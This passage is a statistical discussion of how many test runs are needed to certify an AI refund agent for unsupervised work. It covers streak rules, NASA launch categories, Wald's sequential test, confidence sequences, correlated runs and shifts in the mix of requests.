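Published advice often calls for far fewer runs. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends running an agent on a fixed task, typically 10 to 50 times, and checking that its success rate reaches a threshold. The threshold is 80 percent for a task that should succeed 90 percent of the time, to allow for chance, and 100 percent for a safety-critical task.

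Fifty runs without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, only that an agent's success rate is at least 94.2 percent, and ten show only that it is at least 74.1 percent. An agent that fails 2 percent of the time, four times the rate the retailer allows, would complete 50 runs without a failure 36 percent of the time. An agent that just meets the 99.5 percent threshold would fail at least one of the 50 runs, and so fail the test, 22 percent of the time. Fifty runs also can't produce an observed success rate of 99.5 percent, because a single failure lowers it to 98 percent.

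The advice works better for its intended purpose of detecting when a change to the model or the prompt has broken something. If an update cut the agent's success probability to 80 percent, ten runs would include at least one failure 89 percent of the time, and 50 runs almost certainly would. An operator can sensibly run such a test after every update, as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence that the agent can work unsupervised.

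*RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, runs each task ten times and warns that this leaves a margin of error of about 19 percentage points when the success rate is near 90 percent. It recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about individual tasks, though the margin at 100 runs is still about 6 points.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs and recommends calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect a given improvement. Detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs per task, and a gain of one point takes about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed, so the retailer's test also becomes very long when an agent is only slightly better than the threshold.

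### What certification has cost in recent agent studies

A thousand runs can be enough when an agent's success rate is far from the threshold. Yeon and colleagues studied agents that choose a tool from a list, and added useless tools with labels such as "official" or "v2". Each trial lasted ten rounds and counted as a success only if the agent chose a suitable tool every time. After 1,000 trials, the exact upper bound on the success probability was about 20 percent, which is low enough to show that the agent was unreliable under those conditions. A few more or fewer failures would not have changed that conclusion.

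Showing that an agent is good enough is harder. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to certify which of several recovery actions works best after an agent has failed. When the best action led by 40 percentage points, 128 runs per action were enough in 97.9 percent of cases. When it led by 6 points, even 512 runs per action were almost never enough. They conclude that certifying the differences typical of such experiments would take hundreds or thousands of runs per action, far more than current budgets allow.

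Xu and colleagues need so many runs partly because they use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between fixed limits and doesn't take advantage of failures being rare. It would require 59,915 refund runs with no failures to demonstrate a 99.5 percent success rate, a hundred times as many as the exact bound. An operator that finds certification takes too many runs should first check which bound it is using.

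Exact bounds can still give weak guarantees for agents that work in sequence. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks through pairs of agents. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90 percent of the tasks that either of them failed, so multiplying their separate success rates would have been wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues combine exact bounds on how often the agents succeed individually and together, without assuming independence. For one four-stage system, this method guaranteed a success rate of only 25 percent, which more detailed measurements of joint success raised to 41 percent.

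*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to the retailer's problem, because its method is meant to certify when an automated grader can replace human review. At practical budgets, the method could rarely certify the grader's passes. It mostly let people stop checking runs that the grader had marked as failures, but the retailer wants to stop checking refunds that look correct.

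## Consecutive successes, rolling windows and repeated tests

The two tests that can demonstrate a 99.5 percent success rate in at most 1,000 runs require either 598 runs with no failures or 1,000 runs with at most one failure. Both assume that the retailer fixes the number of runs in advance and tests once. In practice, an operator may wait for a long enough string of successes, watch a dashboard that updates after every run, or adjust an agent that failed and test it again. Each of these gives a weak agent extra chances to pass.

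### Waiting for a streak

A streak rule promotes an agent once it reaches a set number of successes in a row. Unlike a fixed test of the same length, it lets the agent continue after a failure, with the count reset to zero, so any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually pass.

The average wait depends on the true success probability *p* and the length of the streak, *k*. The agent starts a new attempt at the beginning and after every failure, and each attempt reaches *k* successes with probability *p*^*k*. An appendix to *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026) proves that the number of failures before the first streak follows a geometric distribution, which has a mean of (1 − *p*^*k*) / *p*^*k*. Since a share 1 − *p* of all runs fail on average, dividing by 1 − *p* converts failures into runs:

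expected runs = (1 − *p*^*k*) / ((1 − *p*) *p*^*k*)

*Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k* (2022) traces the problem back to the era of the eighteenth-century mathematician De Moivre. In *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*, Mane (2023) derives the same formula by a different method and also gives the variance.

An agent that succeeds on 99 percent of runs has a 36.6 percent chance (*p*^*k*) of passing a fixed test of 100 clean runs. If it keeps running until it has 100 successes in a row, it takes about 173 runs and fails 1.73 times on average. Over 1,000 runs, it is almost certain to have such a streak somewhere.

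A longer streak is harder to reach by luck, but it has the same flaw. The table is based on a streak of 598 successes, the number needed to demonstrate a 99.5 percent success rate in a fixed test, and an assumed volume of 5,200 refunds a year.

| True success probability | No failures in the first 598 runs | Average runs to 598 in a row | Reaches 598 in a row within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 0.25% | 40,700 | 11% |
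| 99.5% | 5% | 3,800 | 76% |
| 99.9% | 55% | 820 | Over 99.9% |

The risk of promoting an agent with a 99.5 percent success rate has risen from 5 percent to 76 percent. On average, such an agent fails 19 times before promotion, and none of those failures count against it. The wait also varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 3,350 runs by Mane's formula, nearly as large as the mean.

A short streak of successes proves little. A rule requiring 100 in a row would have promoted the retailer's own agent whatever order its five failures came in. Those failures divide the 995 successes into at most six stretches, so at least one stretch must contain 166 or more.

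Starting the count again after a failure can be reasonable if an engineer has found and fixed the cause, because the old failures came from an earlier version of the agent. Each restart is a new test, however, and the retailer can allow for that by limiting the number of attempts. With three attempts and a total error of 5 percent, each attempt can have at most a 1.67 percent chance of wrongly promoting an agent with a 99.5 percent success rate, which requires 817 clean runs instead of 598.

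### NASA's flight records

NASA similarly uses flight records to choose commercial rockets for its spacecraft. It set this policy in directive NPD 8610.7D (NASA, 2008) and revalidated it in May 2023. A NASA fact sheet (2023) describes three categories. Category 1, high risk, is for new rockets with little or no flight history. Category 2 requires a limited history of successful flights that represents 89 percent demonstrated reliability, and Category 3 requires a longer history that represents 95 percent.

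The fact sheet doesn't give the number of flights required or the confidence level, but the percentages match streaks of 6 and 14 successful flights at 50 percent confidence. The calculation is the same as for clean refund runs, with 0.5 in place of 0.05. It gives 0.5^(1/6) = 0.891 for 6 flights and 0.5^(1/14) = 0.952 for 14.

Fifty percent confidence is a low standard. A rocket with a true reliability of 95 percent completes 14 flights in a row about half the time, and one with 90 percent reliability does so 23 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, 14 consecutive successes demonstrate only 80.7 percent reliability, and 6 demonstrate 60.7 percent. A rocket would need 59 consecutive successful flights to demonstrate 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, and many rockets never fly that often. At 50 percent confidence, the refund agent would need 139 consecutive clean runs.

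NASA can accept such a short record partly because its certification also examines the rocket's design and testing, and its maker's management systems and approach to risk. NASA then matches the rocket to the payload. The most important missions, such as the James Webb Space Telescope, may fly only on Category 3 rockets, while a cheap, simple satellite may fly on a rocket that NASA hasn't certified at all. A retailer could similarly stop reviewing an agent's $10 refunds after a short record, but require much more evidence before it stops reviewing large ones.

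Retries are also expensive for rockets, while a software team can run the same test again overnight. A rocket that succeeds on 90 percent of its flights would need about 34 flights on average to reach 14 successes in a row, and its maker would have to pay for every launch and explain every failure.

### Retests and many versions

Suppose the retailer returns to its original rule of at most five failures in 1,000 runs. An agent with a true success probability of 99.0 percent has a 6.6 percent chance of passing. If it can take the test ten times, with new runs each time, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.934^10, or about 50 percent.

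Ten such tests would take the retailer nearly two years, but shorter tests can be repeated quickly. An agent that succeeds on 98 percent of runs has a 36 percent chance of completing 50 runs without a failure. If it can take that test five times, it has a 90 percent chance of passing at least once, and this takes at most 250 runs.

Testing several versions at once has the same effect. If a team writes 20 versions of the agent's instructions and each version succeeds 99.0 percent of the time, the chance that at least one passes the 1,000-run test is about 74 percent, even if each version is tested only once. A version that passes will have succeeded in at least 99.5 percent of its test runs, but its true failure rate is still 1 percent, twice the maximum allowed.

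The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 versions and a total error of 5 percent, each version is allowed 0.25 percent and needs 1,196 clean runs. When *AgentAssay* tests one agent on several scenarios, it uses a refinement called the Holm-Bonferroni method, which applies the full correction to the strongest result, a slightly weaker one to the next strongest, and so on. The retailer would usually need fewer runs if it picked the best version on one set of runs and then tested only that version on fresh runs, since that test again takes 598 clean runs.

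Both corrections require a complete count of the attempts. If the team deletes the logs of 19 failed versions and the twentieth passes, the remaining record looks the same as that of a single successful test.

### Rolling windows

A rolling window covers the most recent runs or actions, such as the 50-action window that AWS describes. Each new one replaces the oldest. Operators like windows because they reflect current performance, and successes from before the window don't count in favor of an agent that has got worse.

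However, updating a window after every run also means testing the agent after every run. A window that allows no failures is a streak rule. The agent with a 98 percent success rate usually fails a fixed test that requires 50 clean runs, but under a rolling window of 50 it reaches 50 successes in a row after about 87 runs on average.

Windows that allow some failures are harder to analyse, because neighbouring windows share nearly all their runs and so aren't independent. Non-overlapping windows still give a minimum for the chance of passing. Over 10,000 runs, a 1,000-run window has 9,001 possible positions, and ten of them can be chosen without overlap. The 99.0 percent agent has about a 50 percent chance of meeting the bar in at least one of those ten, so its chance over all 9,001 must be higher.

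The timing of a promotion can also be misleading, because once the window is full, the number of failures in it can fall only when an old failure drops out. Suppose the agent has six failures in its first 1,000 runs, one of them on run 12. Its success rate is 99.4 percent, which is too low to qualify. If the next 12 runs succeed, run 12 leaves the window and the agent qualifies on run 1,012. The retailer has learned almost nothing new about the agent from those 12 runs, since even an agent with a 99.0 percent success rate has an 89 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

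Chance can also make an agent that meets the bar appear to miss it. An agent whose true success probability is exactly 99.5 percent has more than five failures in about 38 percent of 1,000-run windows. Over ten separate windows, it falls below the bar at least once 99 percent of the time. If the retailer used the same bar for promotion and demotion, this agent would repeatedly gain and lose its authority even though its reliability hadn't changed.

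### Checking a valid bound too often

Replacing the observed success rate with an exact confidence bound helps, but it doesn't correct for repeated checking. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen before seeing any data, and describes using the data to choose the size as a well-known form of "p-hacking".

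Suppose the retailer tests the agent at each point where the exact bound could allow promotion, from 598 runs with no failures to 2,100 runs with five, and promotes it as soon as it passes. An agent with a 99.5 percent success rate would pass each of these six tests at most 5 percent of the time, but it would pass at least one about 13 percent of the time. That chance keeps rising if the retailer continues testing past 2,100 runs.

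Fixing the number of runs would restore the guarantee but waste effort. An agent that fails three times in its first 50 runs clearly isn't ready, and completing the other 950 would add little. Sequential methods let the retailer stop early and still control the error.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. It compares two possible success probabilities and keeps a running score of which one explains the record better. For the refund agent, it could work like this:

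1. The retailer picks a success probability that is too low to promote, 99.5 percent, and one that it definitely wants to promote, 99.9 percent.
2. It accepts a 5 percent chance of promoting the first agent (α) and a 10 percent chance of refusing the second (β).
3. Each success adds ln(0.999 / 0.995) = 0.00401 to the score. Each failure adds ln(0.001 / 0.005) = −1.609.
4. The retailer promotes the agent if the score reaches ln((1 − β) / α) = 2.89 and refuses it if the score falls to ln(β / (1 − α)) = −2.25. Until then, it continues testing.

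Dividing the scores and thresholds by 0.00401 makes them easier to read. A success then adds 1 point and a failure subtracts 401. The agent passes at 721 points and fails at −561.

Suppose the agent's five failures came on runs 150, 390, 580, 760 and 940. It has 149 − 401 = −252 points after the first failure and −414 after the second, so the test continues both times. After the third it has 577 successes and three failures, or about −626 points, and the retailer refuses the promotion after run 580 without waiting for the other 420 runs.

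An agent without failures would pass after 721 runs. On average, the test takes about 1,070 runs for an agent that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and about 620 for one that succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, compared with about 1,550 for a fixed test with similar error rates. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average at the two chosen probabilities. Wald's limits are approximate, and the real error rates here are about 5.2 and 6 percent. A retailer that needs a strict 5 percent limit can promote at ln(1 / 0.05) = 3.00 instead, which an agent without failures reaches after 747 runs.

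The test doesn't give a reliable result for an agent whose success rate lies between the two probabilities. An agent that succeeds 99.7 percent of the time may pass or fail, and the test may take a long time to finish. A refusal also has to stand, because if the retailer resets the score to zero whenever an agent fails the test, it has created another streak rule.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one for each point at which the operator might check the results. Each ordinary 95 percent interval has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true value, but the chance that all of them do may be much lower. With a 95 percent confidence sequence, the chance that all the intervals contain the true value is at least 95 percent. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as moving "for all *t*" inside the probability statement.

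This removes the need for a stopping rule. According to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), an experimenter may always collect more data and stop at any time for any reason. The error guarantee would still hold if the retailer looked at the figures every day, extended the test twice, and promoted the agent the day before a busy holiday.

An easy way to build one is to divide the permitted error among the looks. *BARS* (2026) gives look number *t* a share of 6δ / (π²*t*²), where δ is the total permitted error. The shares never add up to more than δ, however many looks there are, because the sum of 1/*t*² over all *t* is π²/6. The table applies the method to the retailer's 99.5 percent bar, with a total error of 5 percent and one look every 1,000 runs.

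| Runs so far | Error allowed at this look | Failures allowed | Failures allowed if this were the only test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.04% | 0 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.76% | 2 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.34% | 5 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 0.19% | 7 | 12 |

With five failures in its first 1,000 runs, the refund agent could pass at 3,000 runs if it didn't fail again, or at 4,000 with up to two more failures.

If the retailer checks the results after every run, this method uses most of the permitted error on early checks that no agent could pass, so an agent would need about 4,000 clean runs to pass. Methods based on the likelihood, meaning the probability of the record under each possible failure rate, require far fewer. *Universal Inference* (2019) proves that confidence sequences of this kind remain valid at any stopping time.

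For example, the retailer can assign weights to possible failure rates, with most of the weight on low ones, and calculate the weighted average of the probability of the agent's record across those rates. It then rules out any failure rate under which the record is at least 20 times less probable than that average. The true rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being ruled out. The agent passes once the retailer has ruled out every failure rate of 0.5 percent or more. The last column below uses Beta(1, 999) weights, which have a mean of 0.1 percent.

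| Failures so far | Runs needed in a single fixed test | Runs needed in the SPRT | Runs needed with a confidence sequence, checked after every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 721 | 705 |
| 1 | 947 | 1,123 | 1,242 |
| 2 | 1,258 | 1,525 | 1,698 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 2,732 | 2,873 |

(The SPRT figures assume that the agent's score hasn't already fallen to the refusal limit.)

If there are no failures, checking after every run requires about 107 extra runs, or roughly a week of refunds. The number of extra runs rises with the number of failures. The weights matter too, so the retailer has to choose them before the first run. It should also be wary of "asymptotic" confidence sequences, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. They rely on the kind of normal approximation that works poorly for five failures in 1,000 runs.

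### AgentAssay's verdicts and savings

*AgentAssay* applies some of these ideas to AI agents. It returns a pass if the whole confidence interval is above the threshold, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The refund agent's interval contains the 99.5 percent threshold, so its verdict is inconclusive. *AgentAssay* sends such cases to a person instead of blocking them automatically. The retailer's staff would therefore keep approving refunds while the agent collects more runs.

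Collecting more runs brings back the problem of repeated checks, because the verdict uses an ordinary confidence interval. In one example, an agent has a 90 percent observed success rate against an 85 percent threshold. The result is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs, but the agent passes after 200. The stated error rate applies if each of these run counts was planned for a separate test, but not if a team keeps extending one test until the verdict changes.

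*AgentAssay* also includes a version of Wald's test, mainly to save money. By its estimate, 100 runs on each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 with agents that cost $5 to $15 per run. The experiments were much cheaper, with 7,605 runs across five models for $227. They covered online shopping, customer support and writing code. One part compared testing methods on four of the models:

| Method | Average new runs per check | Saving | Detection rate reported |
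|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 100 | None | 0% |
| SPRT | 22 | 77.6% | 0% |
| SPRT with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | 79.5% | 86% |
| Full system, using stored logs | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The SPRT stopped at 22 runs every time because every run passed. The experiment included no deliberate faults, so it shows how quickly the test accepts a perfect record but not how well it detects a bad agent. Experiments with deliberate faults were still in preparation.

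The saving also depends on how small a difference the test must detect. *AgentAssay* calculates its baseline of 100 runs for detecting a drop of 10 percentage points. At 95 percent confidence, 22 clean runs show only that the success rate is at least 87 percent, and an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time will complete 22 clean runs about a third of the time. The retailer needs to distinguish 99.5 from 99.9 percent, which took 721 clean runs above. *AgentAssay* suggests a limit of 30 runs per scenario for routine checks of new software versions, which is far too few to make that distinction.

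The SPRT in *AgentAssay* also has its two error rates the wrong way round for promotion. It tests for a drop in quality, so the 5 percent limit applies to failing a good agent, while a bad one may pass up to 10 percent of the time. The worked example also appears to contain an error. It gives an average of 52 runs if the success rate is still 90 percent and 34 if it has fallen to 80 percent, but the paper's formulas give about 54 in both cases.

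A behavioural fingerprint is a list of numbers that describes a run, such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. It can reveal a change in how an agent works even when its success rate stays the same. This is a useful warning, but such a change isn't necessarily a fault, and without known faults to compare against, we can't tell how many of the detected changes mattered.

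The 100 percent saving has little relevance to promotion. The full system achieves it by analysing stored logs instead of running the agent again, but *AgentAssay* says that stored logs can't show whether a new version has got worse, because the new version hasn't produced any yet. The retailer's 1,000 logged refunds provide evidence about the agent already in use without requiring new runs, but they can't replace fresh runs after an update.

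Like the fixed tests, Wald's test and the confidence sequences above assume independent runs from an agent that doesn't change. *AgentAssay* notes that some model providers return a stored answer when a request is repeated. The 22 successes on one test request might then include only one independent result.

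## Whether logged runs predict later ones

Logged refund runs are rarely independent, because similar requests tend to succeed or fail together. A record of 1,000 runs can therefore provide much less information than 1,000 independent runs would. Next month's mix of requests may also differ from last month's.

### What 1,000 correlated runs are worth

Suppose the retailer wants a record quickly and tests its agent on simulated requests. Engineers write 50 templates, such as "kettle arrived cracked" or "wrong colour delivered", and generate 20 requests from each by changing the names, prices and dates. If the agent misreads the policy on wrong colours, it will probably get many of the 20 requests from that template wrong, and the retailer will learn little from the second failure that it didn't learn from the first.

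The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs within a template are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups. At ρ = 0, one run's outcome doesn't help predict the others from its template, and at ρ = 1 all 20 have the same outcome. If an agent fails 0.5 percent of the time overall and ρ is 0.3, a run has about a 30 percent chance of failing given that another run from its template has failed.

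Let *v* be the variance of a single run's outcome and *m* the number of runs per template. The number of successes on one template then has a variance of *mv* from the individual runs, plus ρ*v* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different runs:

variance per template = *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v* = *mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Independent runs would have a variance of *mv*. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish described for surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size:

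design effect = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7

effective sample size = 1,000 / 6.7 ≈ 149

The 1,000 runs therefore estimate the success rate about as precisely as 149 independent ones. The confidence interval is √6.7, or about 2.6, times as wide as it would be if all 1,000 runs were independent.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some data. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers provided as much information as 407 independent ones.

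The size of the effect varies a lot, though. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large, so 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.10 times as large.

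Miller's formula doesn't require a value for ρ, but it does require a label showing which group each run belongs to. If the refund agent's five failures fall on five different templates, the clustered standard error is 0.21 percentage points, almost the same as the ordinary one, but it rises to 0.50 points if all five fall on one template. The observed success rate is 99.5 percent in both cases, so without template labels in the log, a reader can't tell which case applies.

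Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against putting 149 runs into the exact bound, because the bound requires a whole number of independent trials and the design effect only corrects a variance. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure probability drawn from a beta distribution. The choice between the two methods makes a large difference when failures are rare. The table is for an agent whose true success probability is exactly 99.5 percent.

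| Calculation | Chance of 1,000 runs without a failure | Clean runs needed to demonstrate 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.7% | 598 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 | 24% | About 2,100 |
| Exact bound with the effective sample size | 47% | About 4,000 |

The shortcut is too pessimistic here. But even under the beta-binomial model, a perfect record over these 1,000 runs would not demonstrate 99.5 percent.

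Adding templates helps much more than adding runs per template. With 500 templates and two runs each, the design effect falls to 1.3, and the 1,000 runs give as much information as 769 independent runs. Fifty templates is also close to the minimum for clustered standard errors. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual threshold of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal 5 percent error rate has an actual error rate of 8 to 12 percent.

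Correlation within templates matters because the 50 templates are a sample of the situations the agent could meet. No penalty would apply if they covered every kind of refund request the retailer will ever get, in the right proportions, but few retailers could claim that. The correlation can help when the retailer compares two agents on the same templates, since an unusually hard template lowers both scores. *Who Gets Named* compares models this way.

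Real requests also come in groups, even though they aren't generated from templates. If ρ is 0.3, the runs handling forty complaints about one faulty batch of kettles give about as much information as three independent runs.

### Two agents with the same average

Running the same task several times shows whether an agent's failures are limited to particular tasks or can happen on any task. Two similarly named measures use such repeats. Researchers who test code generation use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Both are averaged across tasks.

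An agent that attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times gets these estimates for that task:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The pass^*k* estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With four successes in five attempts, pass^2 is 6/10, or 60 percent. Squaring the observed success rate of 80 percent would give 64 percent, but this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

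Suppose agent A always succeeds on nine of ten tasks and always fails on the tenth, while agent B has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| Correlation between runs of one task, ρ | 1 | 0 |

A developer who can test five patches and keep one that works would prefer agent B. For unsupervised refunds, A is easier to manage, because the retailer can find the one kind of task that A always fails and leave it to staff. But A's record is easier to misread. If the test set omits that kind of task, A scores 100 percent no matter how many times engineers repeat the others.

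The last row of the table can be calculated from the success rate *p* and pass^2:

ρ = (pass^2 − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

An operator can estimate how correlated its runs are by running each test task twice, but it needs a good number of failures for a reasonably precise estimate.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate to get a consistency score. Agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.81. This ratio is nearly useless at the retailer's bar, because an agent with a 99.5 percent chance of passing each task scores 0.99, while one that always fails the same 0.5 percent of tasks and passes the rest scores 1.

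### Consistency in fifteen models

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent real agents are in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the ICML paper behind Princeton's reliability tracker. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench after dropping 24 others because of errors in the tasks or their grading.

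Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with 20 percent probability, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. The table shows the range of scores across the 15 agents on Princeton's public dashboard, where 1 is best.

| Metric | What it measures | Range |
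|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Same result on repeated attempts | 0.55–0.87 |
| Trajectory consistency, types | Same kinds of action each time | 0.77–0.90 |
| Trajectory consistency, order | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resource consistency | Similar cost and time each time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Fault robustness | Success when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Environment robustness | Success when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
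| Prompt robustness | Success when the instruction is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence on tasks it gets right | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

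Outcome consistency is (2*p̂* − 1)² averaged over tasks, where *p̂* is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency must therefore be read alongside accuracy. The dashboard's least accurate agent succeeds 16.7 percent of the time but scores 0.80 for consistency, because it mostly fails the same tasks every time.

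Accuracy and outcome consistency together imply a value for ρ, the correlation between repeated attempts at a task. A rough calculation from the dashboard's averages gives about 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the agent. This is higher than the 0.3 in the template example, as expected when the task is identical each time, so running 50 fixed requests 20 times each may provide even less evidence than 149 independent runs.

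Many models have more trouble with reworded requests than with broken tools. Most recover well from a timeout, but their sensitivity to phrasing varies widely. If all 20 requests from a template share the same wording, the retailer won't find out how its agent handles customers who word the complaint differently. The retailer also can't rely on the agent to flag the refunds it is about to get wrong, because even the best agent assigns higher confidence to a random success than to a random failure only about three times in four.

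The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and excludes safety. It ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent. The small improvement in reliability over 24 months of releases may partly reflect the scale, since several robustness scores were already near 1 and had little room to rise. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version with 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reject the straight-line projection, which would put agents at 100 percent reliability in three years, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

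The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a language model judges the safety violations. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where they could, and this may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The τ-bench sample is also small. If ρ is 0.7, five attempts at each of 26 tasks give about as much information as 34 independent runs per agent, too few to separate agents with similar scores. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not later ones such as GPT-6 Astra.

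The blog post reported outcome consistency of 30 to 75 percent, but the original formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task without a unanimous result. The updated dashboard corrects this, so an agent with four successes in five attempts now scores 0.36 instead of 0. The update also added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

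Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they promote an agent from a pilot to production. Setting these levels for refunds could at least lead the retailer to find out which requests its agent repeatedly gets wrong.

### When the mix of refunds changes

Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 99.9 percent of easy refunds and 95.9 percent of hard ones, such as disputes about who damaged a kettle. If 10 percent of requests are hard, its overall success probability is

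0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 95.9% = 99.5%

If the share of hard requests rises to 40 percent, it becomes

0.6 × 99.9% + 0.4 × 95.9% = 98.3%

The agent hasn't changed, but it now fails on 17 of every 1,000 refunds instead of 5. In the earlier example, review saves more than it costs when the failure rate is above 0.625 percent. With those costs, promotion stops being worthwhile once about 13 percent of requests are hard.

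Stratified reporting means giving a separate result for each kind of request. A log of 1,000 runs from this agent might look like this:

| | Easy refunds | Hard refunds | All refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Observed success rate | 99.9% | 96.0% | 99.5% |
| 95% lower bound | 99.47% | 91.1% | 98.95% |

On these figures, promoting the agent only for easy refunds is better than promoting it for all refunds or for none. At the true rates and the present mix, ending review for all refunds saves an average of 40 cents per request. Ending it only for easy refunds saves about $1.51, because staff still catch most of the mistakes on the hard ones.

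The retailer must be able to sort requests before it knows how they turn out. If staff label a refund "hard" after the agent gets it wrong, the easy group will look perfect no matter how well the agent performs. The retailer can safely sort by the amount, the product and the type of complaint, because it knows these beforehand.

Reweighting uses the same table to predict the success rate under a different mix. The retailer multiplies each group's observed rate by its expected future share and adds the results. If 40 percent of refunds are hard, the predicted rate is 98.3 percent, but this estimate depends heavily on 100 hard runs. The two-sided 95 percent interval for hard refunds is about 90 to 99 percent, so the reweighted rate could be anywhere from 96 to 99.5 percent even if the easy rate is exactly right. Narrowing that range requires more hard cases, and at ten a week, collecting 598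 would take more than a year.

Weighting the logged runs can't make up for a kind of request that the log doesn't contain. Kaur makes the general point about safety tests: if failures occur only on tasks that are common in real use but almost never sampled by the test, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the real failure rate. Setting a limit requires assuming a link between the tested tasks and those in real use.

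One possible link between logged and later runs is a limit on how much the mix of requests can shift. If no kind of request becomes more than *c* times as common as in the log, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of *c*. In the example, hard refunds become four times as common, so the failure rate can be at most 4 × 0.5 = 2 percent, and the actual rate is 1.7 percent. Using the exact upper bound of 1.05 percent instead of 0.5 percent raises the maximum to 4.2 percent.

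Test prompts can differ greatly from real queries. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, using measures of text similarity. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But test designers write such prompts to imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

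Reliability engineers call the expected mix of demands the operational profile, and the classical definition of reliability depends on it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no fixed profile, since it may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers didn't list. A refund agent with three tools is a much easier case than a general assistant, because the retailer has years of past requests and can work out how much the mix usually shifts, for example after Christmas.

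### How promotion changes the mix

Promotion can change which cases the agent handles. If a retailer's staff handled the difficult disputes during the trial and the retailer then cuts the review team, those disputes go to the agent.

Customers may also start asking for refunds over problems they would previously have ignored, once refunds arrive in seconds instead of a day. Staff may give the agent harder work as they come to trust it, which experienced users of Claude Code may have done.

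Review also protected later runs from earlier mistakes, because staff could correct a wrong entry in a customer's record before the next run used it. The trial logs therefore can't show how often wrong entries would cause failures after promotion.

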